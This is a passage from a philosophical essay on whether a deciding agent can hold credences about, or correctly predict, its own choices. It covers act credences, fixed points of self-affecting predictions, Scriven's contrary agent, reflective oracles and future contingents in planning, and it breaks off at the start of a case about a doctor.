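Spohn had already argued that there is no reason to credit a decision maker with a probability for her own act, since she chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn thinks the strong thesis is so plausible because of this simple argument.

Rabinowicz answers that even a useless credence might do no harm. If the diner thought at noon that she would probably order red, and she still remembers her evidence at seven, he sees no reason why she should have to give up the estimate. He also thinks that act credences can save effort, because an agent needn't spend long considering an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. In some problems, an agent's growing confidence that she will do one thing gives her a reason to do another, which is hard to describe without act credences. Spohn replies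 that these are facts about the process of deliberating, and that decision theory was never a theory of that process.

Liu and Price report that James Joyce, the decision theorist, agrees with Spohn and Levi that an act credence can never justify an act. "I will probably order red, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks that the agent's beliefs about what she is deciding help to *cause* what she does. Suppose the diner starts out equally inclined to both wines. She remembers that she is having fish, white begins to look better, and her confidence in "I am deciding on white" rises. When she becomes certain of it, she has decided. Her growing confidence is never a reason to order white, although it helps cause her to order it.

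Joyce acknowledges that the agent seems to be changing her beliefs without learning anything. He relies on Velleman's idea that such beliefs make themselves true and so supply their own evidence. He concludes that a deliberating agent may ignore the evidence she already has about what she is likely to do, and he calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. It is surprising that a critic of Levi would accept this, since the agent's husband would use that same evidence to predict her order.

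### Missing probabilities spread

Hájek thinks the strong thesis is implausible even before one looks at the arguments for it. A person who is deciding is uncertain what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. While still choosing, the diner also seems able to judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than her drinking a shot of petrol.

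His other objections concern what happens to the rest of her beliefs. One of his examples is a man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, who knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that she will worry, because the two would have to be equal. A looser connection is enough to cause the same trouble. Let E be any event whose probability depends on whether the agent does A. By the rules of probability,

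P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not-A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not-A)].

Suppose the courier is still choosing its road, and thinks the parcel has a 0.9 chance of reaching the mill by 10:40 if it goes north and a 0.2 chance if it goes south. If it also gives the parcel's arrival by then an overall probability of 0.55, it must give going north a probability of (0.55 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 0.5. So if it can't assign a probability to its choice of road, it can't assign one to the parcel's arrival either. Spohn and Levi accept this consequence.

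Hájek adds that the thesis conflicts with the standard rules for changing one's mind. Bayesians, who treat rational belief as a matter of probabilities, hold that a person should revise her credences only when she gets new evidence. On the strong thesis, the diner's credence in red disappears when she starts to deliberate and reappears when she finishes, though starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence. Under a related principle, called Reflection, your credence now should equal the credence you expect to have later. At noon the diner expects to have no credence at seven, so she should have none at noon either.

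In his oddest case, you know a lot about an agent's options, tastes and habits, which makes you 80% confident about what she will choose. Then you discover that you are the agent. He says it would be strange if you then had to give up your credence. If you did have to, and you knew only that you were one of two agents, the safe course would be to have no credences about what either will choose.

### Gaps while the answer is being worked out

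In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Yang Liu and Huw Price defend a version of the thesis by arguing that such gaps in information are ordinary. They start from a satellite navigator recalculating a route, an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning, and a tennis call under review. In each case, a source that people normally rely on briefly provides no information. The old route or arrival time may still be on record somewhere, but nobody should act on it.

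They extend the point to belief with the example of a detective, Marple. Until lunch she was 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden thinking it over. A constable who reported that she "is 75% confident" would misdescribe her state, and no other figure would be accurate either. Like any real reasoner, she needs time to update, and while she does, she is between credences.

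Marple isn't choosing anything, yet her case has most of the features that Hájek finds alarming. Her credence about the butler lapses and returns. If she thinks a guilty butler would strike again, her credence that he will strike again lapses too. If she knew before lunch that she would spend the afternoon thinking, Reflection, read literally, would already have required her to suspend judgment that morning. If she realizes that the butler is a man she once saw in a hat shop, her opinion of that man also comes under review. The constable, who knows less than she does, can keep his credence about the butler throughout. Liu and Price conclude that if deliberating is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do, gaps in the agent's credences are no stranger than gaps in Marple's.

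They imagine two machines that choose a direction at random, to show that the gap may depend on how an agent is built. Partial Dice Head tosses an internal coin, moving left on heads and right on tails, and it can think while the coin is in the air. If it knows that the coin is fair, it gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its own processor and tosses that. While the processor is in the air, the machine can't consider any evidence, so it has no credence about which way it will go. If choosing takes up a person's whole attention in the same way, people can't predict a choice while deliberating about it, though a creature with more attention to spare might be able to.

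This is a good answer to the complaint that gaps are intolerable, but it does not show that deliberation has to produce one. Partial Dice Head has no gap, and the random courier, whose source is equally unpredictable, could give itself a 0.7 chance of going north right up to the draw. The comparison with Marple is also imperfect, as Liu and Price acknowledge. Marple has new evidence to absorb, whereas the diner's credence lapses only because the diner has started to choose. Liu and Price need to identify something special to deliberation that makes the gap necessary.

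### Toast, and Moran on transparency

In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision, and she can charge him for the toast if he says yes and then leaves it. The second calls for a forecast, and if he gets it wrong she may be annoyed, but she can't bill him. After a week of wrong forecasts she loses patience and asks, sarcastically, whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order toast today.

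Several things could be wrong with that last question. He may be unable to decide and predict his decision at the same time, the forecast may become trivial as soon as he decides, or his expectation may keep shifting while he makes up his mind, so that reporting it would be pointless. Liu and Price think that all three may be true but that they are practical difficulties. A phone that had learned his habits could overcome the first by making the prediction for him.

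They find a deeper explanation in Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you search your memory. If they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the weather.

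Moran says the same of action. When a person who is free to choose asks himself "What am I going to do now?", he considers what would be good, desirable or feasible, as Daniel did when his friend asked about the wedding, so the question of what he *will* do becomes the question of what *to* do. So when the owner asks the guest whether he will have toast today, and then whether he expects to order any, she has asked him the same thing twice. He will know the answer once he has decided, and it will be ordinary knowledge about a particular person, which she can pass on to the cook. But he gets this knowledge by deciding, and he can't also get it by consulting his record while he is still deciding.

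Liu and Price think this is the correct part of the crowding-out thesis. It also gives them a fuller reply to the case in which the agent turns out to be you. Once you learn this, you can answer the question by deciding, which nobody else can do. When you answer it that way, you set aside the method you were using before.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is verbal. Marple may well remember her old figure of 75%, and the diner may remember thinking at noon that red was likely. If we call these stored figures credences, the strong thesis is trivially false. Similarly, if we count the guest and his phone as one agent, that agent has a credence about toast. Liu and Price say that Moran would not count them as one agent, because the phone takes no responsibility for what the guest decides.

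Liu and Price give a similar diagnosis of the dispute between Joyce and Levi. Levi uses "predicting" to mean forming an opinion from evidence. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief, so for him someone who makes up her mind has thereby predicted what she will do. Levi doesn't deny that people can make up their minds, and Joyce doesn't think they do it by weighing evidence about themselves. Liu and Price conclude that the two men agree about deliberation but use different words for it.

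They think one difference remains, between finding out what one will do and settling it. In their view, Joyce's autonomy thesis follows from this difference, but he states it too weakly. He says that a deliberating agent *need not* fit her beliefs about her acts to the earlier evidence, which suggests that she could still use the evidence but may ignore it. On Moran's account, she has stopped asking the question to which it is relevant. This also explains why "I will probably do it" is no reason to do it. While she is deciding, her view of what she will do has to come from her reasons, so it can't be one of them. She can still act on the memory of a prediction, for instance to prove herself right. Likewise, the note-reading courier can go north because it wrote "north" at 9:00, but it is then acting on the fact that it wrote the word, not treating the word as evidence of where it will go.

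This reconciliation gives up much of what Spohn and Levi set out to defend. Hájek observes that a person can have a credence without attending to it, so the fact that she isn't consulting her record doesn't show that she has no opinion. The philosopher Howard Sobel similarly remarked to Rabinowicz that if someone interrupts your deliberation to ask what you think you will do, you can usually find an opinion to start from, and it would be odd to say that you had only just formed it. Price had suggested in a 2015 talk that act credences may exist during deliberation but be "muted", meaning that they don't guide the decision. Hájek calls this a retreat, and he seems to be right. The claim that a deliberating agent has no act credences is much harder to defend than the claim that her act credences can't settle what to do.

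### Treating one's own conduct as a forecast

The narrower claim matters outside decision theory. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend who has come into some money and says he is going to gamble it away. You mention better uses for it, such as repairs, and he agrees they are better. He says he is only predicting that he will gamble, not recommending it, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His evidence may be excellent, but he seems wrong to treat what he will do as something to speculate about when it is his to decide.

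Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply to Hájek, takes up a harder case from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which will take months of training, and she has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. If she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to try. Now suppose she always keeps her resolutions, but the organizers choose the runners by lottery and she has a 30% chance of a place. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but Vavova thinks the woman herself should view them differently, because keeping up the training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she treats her perseverance as a matter of luck, she is mistaken about what she controls, and she may bring about the failure she predicts.

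Levi's thesis doesn't remove this difficulty, because he allows predictions about later choices. The mornings on which she might stay in bed are weeks away, so he has no objection to her figure of 30%. Vavova wants her to keep that figure in mind. She says that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out, and that a person's record is still relevant to how she should go about something difficult. A longtime smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try to stop all at once, without help, in the most stressful month of the year.

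## Whether a prediction can stay correct once the agent believes it

The would-be marathon runner who reads her 30% figure may get discouraged and give up, or she may train harder to prove it wrong. The figure described her chances before she read it and may not describe them afterwards. An agent that predicts its own choice has the same difficulty, because it needs a prediction that fits the evidence and will still be right once the agent believes it.

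Suppose the note-reading courier writes down at 9:00 a probability p that it will go north, then reads the note before choosing at 10:00. The courier's response function, r(p), gives the chance that it goes north after reading p. The note stays correct if r(p) = p, meaning that this chance equals the probability in the note. Such a p is called a fixed point. A firm note corresponds to p = 1 if it says "I will go north" and p = 0 if it says "I will go south".

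### Four ways of responding to the note

| Courier | Chance of north after reading p | Notes that stay correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the note | 0.7 for every p | 0.7 |
| Partly follows it | 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 |
| Conforming | 0 if p is below 0.5, 0.5 at 0.5, 1 above | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Contrary, with a coin | 1 if p is below 0.5, 0.5 at 0.5, 0 above | 0.5 |
| Contrary, without a coin | 1 if p is below 0.5, 0 at 0.5 and above | none |

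The courier that ignores its note is in the same position as the random courier. It can predict its own choice as it would predict the weather, because nothing it writes affects the outcome.

We can think of the courier that partly follows its note as going north two times in ten and south three times in ten whatever the note says. The other five times, it goes north with probability p, the number in the note, so its overall chance of going north is 0.2 + 0.5p. If it writes 0.9, that chance is 0.65. If it corrects the note to 0.65, the chance falls to 0.525, and the next correction lowers it to 0.4625. Each correction halves the distance from 0.4. The courier can skip these corrections by solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p and writing 0.4 at the start.

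The conforming courier takes whichever road its note says is more likely, and tosses a coin if the note gives north a probability of 0.5. A note that gives either road a probability of 1 stays correct, so the courier has what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. A note of 0.5 also stays correct, but a slightly different one would not, since a note of 0.51 would send the courier north for certain. Even someone who knows this response function can't tell where the courier will go without knowing what it will write.

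The contrary courier does the opposite. A note giving a 0.9 chance of going north sends it south, and a note giving 0.1 sends it north. The only figure that stays correct is 0.5, and only if the courier flips a coin when it reads that figure. Without a coin, it must respond to 0.5 in a fixed way, so its chance of going north is 0 or 1 and the prediction is wrong.

### Why a continuous response always has a fixed point

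A response function is continuous if a small enough change in the note makes only a small change in the chance. Every continuous response function has at least one fixed point, because the difference r(p) − p must equal zero for some p. The difference is r(0) when p is 0, which can't be negative, and r(1) − 1 when p is 1, which can't be positive. Since the difference changes continuously between those values, it must be zero somewhere, and there r(p) = p.

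No note stays correct for the contrary courier without a coin, because its chance of going north jumps from 1 to 0 as p, the chance stated in the note, rises. If its chance of going north instead fell steadily from 1 to 0 as p rose from 0.49 to 0.51, a note of 0.5 would stay correct. With three or more roads, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some note stays correct if the courier's chances of taking each road vary continuously with the chances stated in the note.

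This guarantees that a correct note exists, but the courier may not find it by repeatedly correcting its prediction. If r(p) = 1 − p, the fixed point is 0.5, but a courier that starts with 0.9 will keep switching between 0.9 and 0.1. The guarantee also assumes that the courier can write any probability. If the courier that partly follows its note can write only "north" or "south", then "north" has a 0.7 chance of being true and "south" a 0.8 chance, so the courier can't be certain of either.

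### Popper's argument against self-prediction

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even in a world governed by classical physics, no machine can fully predict its own future states. As Fink reconstructs the argument in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, making a prediction changes the machine, so it needs a second prediction that accounts for that change, then a third that accounts for the change made by the second, and so on. Popper inferred that such a machine also can't calculate its own effect on the things it interacts with, and so can't predict a second machine that is predicting the first.

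Fink objects that the machine might solve for the prediction and its effects together, finding an answer consistent with both. The courier that partly follows its note does this when it writes 0.4. Its corrections would never end either, but that doesn't show that no prediction is correct. Popper still has a point about predicting *all* of a machine's states, since the machine would need a complete description of itself that included the description, but the courier only has to predict which of two roads it will take.

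In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács defends the stronger conclusion that no physical agent can predict its own decision. She imagines Peter, who knows everything about his own brain and reads a prediction of his decision from a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction may now be out of date, and he can never allow for this in advance. But a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. For example, every note the random courier writes changes its memory, but its chance of going north stays at 0.7.

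### MacKay on what the chooser should believe

Donald MacKay, a Scottish scientist who studied the brain, thought that people would be free even if their brains were as predictable as clockwork. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he describes someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer who knew every detail of her brain, and everything that could affect it, might predict her choice as long as he didn't tell her the prediction. He could not offer her a prediction that was bound to come true, because reading it would change the brain state on which he had based it. If he adjusted the prediction to allow for this effect, he would also have to allow for the effect of the adjustment, and so on.

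MacKay separates voluntary from involuntary actions by whether a prediction of the action can stay correct once the agent believes it. Once a sneeze is far enough along, you can't stop it even if someone tells you it is coming. But if someone tells you that you are about to choose porridge, he has only given you another opportunity to make up your mind.

MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, admits that a forecast can sometimes allow for its own effect. Reading a description of your breathing might make you breathe faster, but a scientist could work out a fixed point, a description that would be accurate once you had read it. MacKay denies that the scientist could do the same for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because your brain would already have to be in the state that reading the description would produce.

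This may explain why you can't read an accurate account of your brain's state at the moment of reading, but a forecast of your breakfast is about a later event. If you would have porridge after being told that you will, the scientist can truthfully tell you that you will. Fink makes much the same objection, that a prediction may take account of its own announcement.

MacKay can retreat to a narrower claim. According to *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science* (Coghill, 2023), he held that no prediction of a choice has an "unconditional claim" to the chooser's assent. On one reading, a prediction has such a claim only if it would be correct whether or not the chooser accepted it. The random courier's 0.7 meets this condition. The conforming courier's "north" doesn't, because if the courier had written "south", it would have gone south and "north" would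 have been wrong. The conforming courier therefore makes no mistake by declining to write "north".

The claim holds for any agent whose choice depends on what it predicts, but it doesn't follow that such an agent can't predict itself correctly. A prediction of 0.4 fails the same test, since the courier's chance would have been 0.65 if it had written 0.9. But 0.4 is still the only figure that courier can correctly write. Separately, Coghill thinks that MacKay's argument commits a modal fallacy, but that restating it in terms of possible worlds would save its conclusion.

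### Scriven's contrary agent

In 1965 Michael Scriven described an agent determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. Takács illustrates the difficulty with an example based on one of Richard Holton's. A box has a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. A predictor with unlimited computing power knows the laws of nature and exactly how the box works. By 11:59 it must press a button if it predicts blue, and leave the button alone if it predicts red. A simple circuit in the box lights the red bulb if the predictor has pressed the button and the blue bulb if it hasn't.

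The predictor has enough information, but it knows that whichever answer it gives will be wrong. Like the contrary courier without a coin, the box has no fixed point, meaning that no answer stays correct once the predictor gives it.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, conclude that determinism allows an observer outside the universe to predict everything in it, but doesn't guarantee that a predictor inside it can do the same. According to Takács, they think the paradox arises only if the predictor belongs to the same universe as the system, its prediction reaches the system, and the system does the opposite of what was predicted. If the predictor presses the button but also writes "red" on paper that the circuit can't detect, that written prediction will be correct.

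Hiding the prediction from the agent doesn't help if the agent can work it out. Scriven's agent has the same data and computing power as the predictor, so it can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite of what was predicted. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed without argument that the predictor and the agent could both finish their calculations. The predictor has to reproduce the agent's calculation, which is itself an attempt to reproduce the predictor's. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and there may be no amounts that are enough for both.

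For example, suppose the courier spends the hour before 10:00 trying to repeat the dispatcher's calculation, and goes north if the calculation isn't finished by then. A dispatcher with a much faster computer can simulate the whole hour, see that the courier runs out of time, and correctly predict that the courier will go north. If the courier had the faster computer, the dispatcher might run out of time instead. So Scriven's agent can defeat some predictors, but Scriven hasn't shown that it can defeat all of them.

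Victor Gijsbers, whose analysis Takács accepts, compares the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing supposed that such a program existed and constructed a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior, then does the opposite. Similarly, no method of prediction can work for every system that can carry out that method, wherever the predictor is. But any particular contrary system may still be predictable by a method it can't carry out.

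Philosophers disagree about how much the paradox of predictability matters. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) maintains that it has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks it is worse than people have realized and that existing solutions are inadequate.

### Buridan's bridge

The fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan imagined Plato guarding a bridge. Plato promises to let Socrates cross if the first thing Socrates says is true, and to throw him into the water if it is false. Socrates says, "You will throw me into the water." If Plato throws him in, Socrates has spoken the truth, and Plato should have let him cross. If Plato lets him cross, Socrates has spoken falsely, and Plato should have thrown him in.

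Buridan answered that Socrates's statement is a future contingent whose truth depends on what Plato goes on to do. He thought Plato should not have made the promise and doesn't have to keep it. Dale Jacquette argued in 1991 that the promise covers only statements that are clearly true or clearly false, so Plato can let Socrates cross or throw him in without breaking it. On Buridan's simpler answer, Plato can throw Socrates in, and Socrates will then have been right, but Plato can't keep his promise whatever he does.

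Plato's position differs slightly from the contrary courier's. The courier responds to the word on its note, which is already there at 9:00, while Plato has promised to respond to the truth of what Socrates says, which depends on what Plato does. We can easily build a courier that takes the opposite road from the one named on its note, but not one that goes south if its note is true and north if it is false. Once that courier had written "north", taking either road would break the rule.

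If Socrates had said "You will let me cross", Plato could have kept his promise either by letting him cross, which would have made the statement true, or by throwing him in, which would have made it false. Similarly, both firm notes stay correct for the conforming courier.

### How reflective oracles avoid the contradiction

A correct note exists for the contrary courier if the courier can toss a coin. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use randomness in a similar way to let programs make queries about each other and themselves. Their main example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

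Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have access to each other's code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second will predict this and choose tails, but then the first would have predicted that and chosen tails too. Every pair of choices leads to a similar contradiction. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, since each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. The economist Ken Binmore concluded in 1987 that a machine can't both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game.

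In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Given a program M that always outputs 0 or 1, and a number p, it reports whether the probability that M outputs 1 is above or below p:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers 0.
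- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of answering 1.

Now take a contrary program, which asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5 and then outputs the opposite of the answer:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than 0.5, M would output 1 with probability above 0.5, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, which would make q equal to 1. If q were more than 0.5, the oracle would always have to answer 0, which would make q equal to 0. Only q = 0.5 is consistent. If M asked about 0.6 instead of 0.5, q would have to be 0.4, so the oracle's two answers aren't always equally likely.

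Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for all such programs at once. Their proof uses a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that allow a range of values at some points. When M's probability is exactly p, the oracle may randomize its answer with any probability. This range fills the gap where the oracle's answer would otherwise jump, as the coin does for the contrary courier.

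They also consider players who use the oracle to choose the action with the best expected consequences. These players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, each chooses heads half the time. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. So when a game has several equilibria, the rules don't determine which one the players will reach, just as the conforming courier's response function doesn't determine which note it will write.

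The oracle gives a correct probability for the contrary program, but not a correct firm prediction. The program always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, so every answer would be wrong if we read it as a forecast of what the program was about to do. The oracle's rules still allow these answers, because the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5, and at that probability the oracle may answer either 0 or 1.

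### A false note still has a truth value

Suppose the contrary courier has no coin and writes "I will go north" at 9:00. Once the note is in its memory and nothing can alter it, only the south road is possible. The note is therefore determinately false, so it is false on all the theories of future contingents. "The courier will go south" is true, and the dispatcher can say so as long as the courier doesn't hear her. If the courier had instead written that it would go south, it would go north, and the prediction would be false.

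So an agent can lack a correct prediction of its choice even though there is already a truth about what it will choose. It can also have a correct prediction while its choice is still open, as when the random courier puts its chance of going north at 0.7. Whether a response function has a fixed point is therefore independent of whether the choice is settled.

MacKay would not accept this. He defined the truth as "something that anyone would be right to believe". The chooser would be wrong to believe the observer's forecast, so in his view the forecast may be valid for the observer but isn't true. He thought she should believe instead that she has a decision to make, and that it won't be made unless she makes it. He would also object to the example, since he held that computers handle only symbols of beliefs and don't believe anything.

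We can meet that objection by replacing the courier with a person. Major Hume, a member of MacKay's audience, did this by imagining a physiologist who works out that a man will choose prunes, just to be contrary, if he is told he will choose porridge. The physiologist tells the man "porridge" and writes down "prunes". MacKay replied that the man ought not to believe what he is told, and that the written prediction would no longer be valid if the man were shown it.

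Both points are correct, but if the man then eats prunes, the physiologist's note was surely true. MacKay himself said that a silent observer of a deterministic brain could make "an accurate forecast", and it is hard to see how a forecast could be accurate without being true. His definition also implies that "It is raining and MacKay doesn't believe that it is" could not be true, since it is a blindspot for him. If he allowed that it can be true, he would need to explain why the physiologist's note is different.

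### Ismael on agents inside the world they describe

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael defends a related view without MacKay's definition of truth. She imagines asking a computer full of facts about the world, "Is the answer that is about to appear on your screen 'no'?" If "no" appears, the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa. Ismael calls this negative interference, because giving the answer makes it wrong. Yet the question is about an ordinary physical event, and any other computer could answer it truthfully. A self-fulfilling prophecy is positive interference. If we ask the computer which word is about to appear on its screen, any word it displays will be correct.

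Ismael thinks that whenever people try to predict their own actions, negative interference is possible, meaning that the prediction may lead them to do something else. For example, you might settle on the cautious option after a night of deliberation, then hear your partner say "I knew you'd do that" and angrily do the opposite. Much of the evidence about what you will do bears on your action only through your decision. You can't use it to predict the action without first predicting the decision, and once you have decided, it adds nothing. She concludes that all you can do is decide.

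In her view, this is more than ignorance, because no fact about what you will do is well defined independently of your attempt to find it out. By contrast, if you turn on the light to see whether your children are asleep and wake them, there was already a fact about whether they were asleep before you looked. She compares trying to find out what you will do to reaching for something floating in water and pushing it away with the movement of your arm.

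A prediction can be stable even though, as Ismael rightly says, any prediction can be a reason to do something else. Someone who hears that she will have coffee can have tea just to defy the prediction, but she usually won't. The courier that partly follows its note also interferes with its own prediction, yet a prediction of 0.4 is stable.

Her point about facts also needs care, because which road the contrary courier takes depends on what it writes. No fact about the road is independent of the courier's attempt to predict it, but given that it has written "north", it is a fact that it will go south. Ismael's discussion of the computer supports this. She points out that if we refused to give a truth value to a statement about the word on the screen, we would also have to refuse one to statements about a camera that records the word and a person who reads it out.

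Ismael would probably answer that this describes the courier from outside, and that an agent can't take such a view of itself. She accepts that from a detached perspective "there is only what is", but she denies that anyone inside the universe can conceive of the whole of it independently of their own actions. That may well be so, but the dispatcher is inside the universe too, and to be right about the courier she only needs to keep her prediction from it.

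Ismael also argues from relativity that the future is open to an agent. Even if the laws are deterministic, the events that could have influenced you up to now do not together fix what you will do next, because influences from elsewhere may still be on their way. A burst of radiation that no one on Earth could have detected at 9:00 might reach the depot at 9:30 and corrupt the courier's memory. The events that could have influenced the courier by 9:00 would then have left both roads possible, although the state of the whole universe at that time left only one.

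A particular agent's firm prediction is therefore already true or false if everything that will affect its choice is settled, including what it will predict and how it will respond. This is so even if the agent could never hold a correct prediction. If some of these things are still open and the choice depends on them, the prediction is a future contingent, like the random courier's.

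## Whether a plan may rest on what the agent will later choose

A plan usually relies on choices that the agent has not made yet. Suppose step 3 of the courier's plan for the day is "take the north road" and step 4 is "unload at the mill". Step 4 is pointless unless the courier takes the north road at step 3. Whether the plan therefore requires a statement about that later choice to be true depends on what step 3 means.

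### Three readings of a step in a plan

Someone who writes "Step 3: take the north road" may be making a prediction, expressing a commitment, or giving a conditional instruction.

| Reading | What makes it correct | What counts as failure | Does it need a truth value now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: "At step 3 I will take the north road" | The courier takes that road at step 3 | The courier takes another road, so the planner made an error of fact | Only if the planner has to treat it as already true, and a probability may be enough |
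| Commitment: "I am resolved to take the north road" | The road is a good choice and the courier is able to take it | The courier drops the step or can't carry it out | No |
| Conditional instruction: "If the van is loaded and the road is open, take the north road" | Taking the road in those conditions serves the aim of the plan | The courier ignores the instruction when the conditions hold, or follows it and misses the aim | No, because an instruction is neither true nor false |

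Unlike a prediction, a commitment is not a claim about what will happen, but it often needs a prediction to go with it. Suppose the courier has to book an unloading bay at the mill before leaving. Booking makes sense only if the courier expects to get there. Stephen White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* summarizes Michael Bratman's account of intention, on which an intention rules out conflicting options and lets the agent take its future circumstances for granted while it works out the rest of the plan. It seems the agent can take them for granted only if it assumes it will carry out the intention.

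With a conditional instruction, the courier doesn't have to predict its own choice, as long as it can wait to see whether the conditions hold. It can leave the unloading until it reaches the mill, but it has to make the booking before then. So an agent has to predict its own later choice whenever it must do something now that will be useful only if it makes that choice.

### Confidence in a statement that is not true

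Critics of open-future views argue that if a prediction isn't true yet, it deserves no confidence, and that nobody who holds an open-future view can plan rationally. Seymour, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and Betting*, illustrates the objection with a lunch date. She has told a friend "I will meet you at noon." On the view that all future contingents are false, her prediction is false. If she knows that, it seems she should give it a probability of 0 and not bother to set out. But "I will not meet you at noon" is false too, so she should also give a probability of 0 to staying away.

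MacFarlane says this is one of the problems that most philosophers working on future contingents, including himself, have thought the all-false view can't overcome. Cariani's book *The Modal Future* calls it the zero credence problem. It arises for chance events as well as choices. In *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, Cariani and Santorio describe Cynthia, who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to wear a Warriors cap or a Giants cap to work. It seems reasonable to be 50% confident that she will wear the Warriors cap tomorrow, but it is hard to see how someone could have that confidence while knowing that the prediction is false.

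Seymour, who defends open-future views, answers by distinguishing between a statement that is true now and one that may become true. Like Prior, she takes "Seabiscuit will win the race" to be true only if he wins in every possible future. If he wins in 70% of them, the statement is false now but has a 70% chance of becoming true. The claim that it has this chance can already be true, because it describes which futures are possible now. Someone deciding whether to bet on Seabiscuit needs only that claim. Similarly, if "I will meet you at noon" is false, that means only that some possible futures don't include the meeting, which is no reason to stay at home.

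Seymour adds that people who believe in a single actual future need a similar distinction. On their view, it may already have been true when you bought your lottery ticket that it would lose, but that doesn't mean somebody rigged the lottery.

Plans also take many things for granted, such as that the world will still exist in five minutes. If that is already settled, the assumption is true on any view. But physics may allow a tiny chance that all the atoms in a room will rush to one corner, and in that case the prediction that they won't is strictly false on Seymour's view. She suggests that people who make such predictions are usually talking only about the futures that are probable enough to plan for, just as someone who says "there's no beer" is usually talking only about the fridge.

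Ignoring unlikely futures works better for single statements than for whole plans. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of going as intended, a planner might reasonably ignore the chance of failure at any one step. But the chance that all ten go as intended is only about 60%, so the planner needs to keep track of the probabilities rather than drop the unlikely futures at every step.

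### Bets and promises

In another of Seymour's examples, a bookie called Sheila refuses to pay a customer who bet on the Colts, even though they won. She says that "the Colts will win" wasn't true when he placed the bet. She clearly should pay. Seymour follows Belnap and Green's suggestion that a person who bets takes on a stake in the outcome, however things turn out. Whether Sheila owes the money depends on the result of the game, not on whether what the customer said was true beforehand.

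We can check this by pricing a bet. A ticket that pays 10 if the random courier goes north pays out in seven of the courier's ten equally likely histories, so it is worth 7 on average. The calculation is the same whether "it will go north" is true, false or neither at 9:00.

Now suppose the buyer thinks the courier is equally likely to be the random courier or a fixed-rule courier whose rule and inputs lead north. On the all-false view, "it will go north" is true only if the courier has the fixed rule, so her credence in that statement should be 0.5. But the chance that the courier goes north is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.85, so the ticket is worth 8.50. Seymour can explain why it is rational to pay up to 8.50, but she has to separate how much to bet on an event from how confident to be that "it will happen" is true, which most people assume should match.

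Todd accepts this sort of rewording. In the *Précis of The Open Future* he says that histories in which these issues get more attention are histories in which something he hopes for happens, instead of saying that he hopes they will get more attention.

To speak of a share of possible futures, we also need a way to weight them. A loaded coin has two possible results, but they aren't equally likely. We can count the random courier's histories only because they are equally likely. In most cases someone has to assign the probabilities, whichever view of truth they hold.

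Promises fit Seymour's account less well than bets do. She suggests that "I will meet you at noon" carries an unspoken "unless something unanticipated happens", which would cover a bus breaking down. But in some possible futures the bus runs on time and the promiser just decides not to go, which her friend wouldn't accept as an exception. A bookmaker could treat a change of mind like a broken bus and adjust the odds for both, but the promiser can't, because whether she changes her mind is up to her. A stake explains this better than a probability does, since by promising she has given herself a reason to go. Seymour leaves open what people should have to anticipate and when they are responsible for failing to.

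### The doctor who may not finish the treatment

An agent's later choices matter most when starting something and not finishing it is worse than never starting. Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, describe a doctor, Stella, who must decide whether to give Bob the first of two injections. Giving both would cure him (worth +10), giving only the first would harm him (−10), and giving neither would leave him ill (0). She can give both, but if she gave the first, she would freely choose not to give the second.

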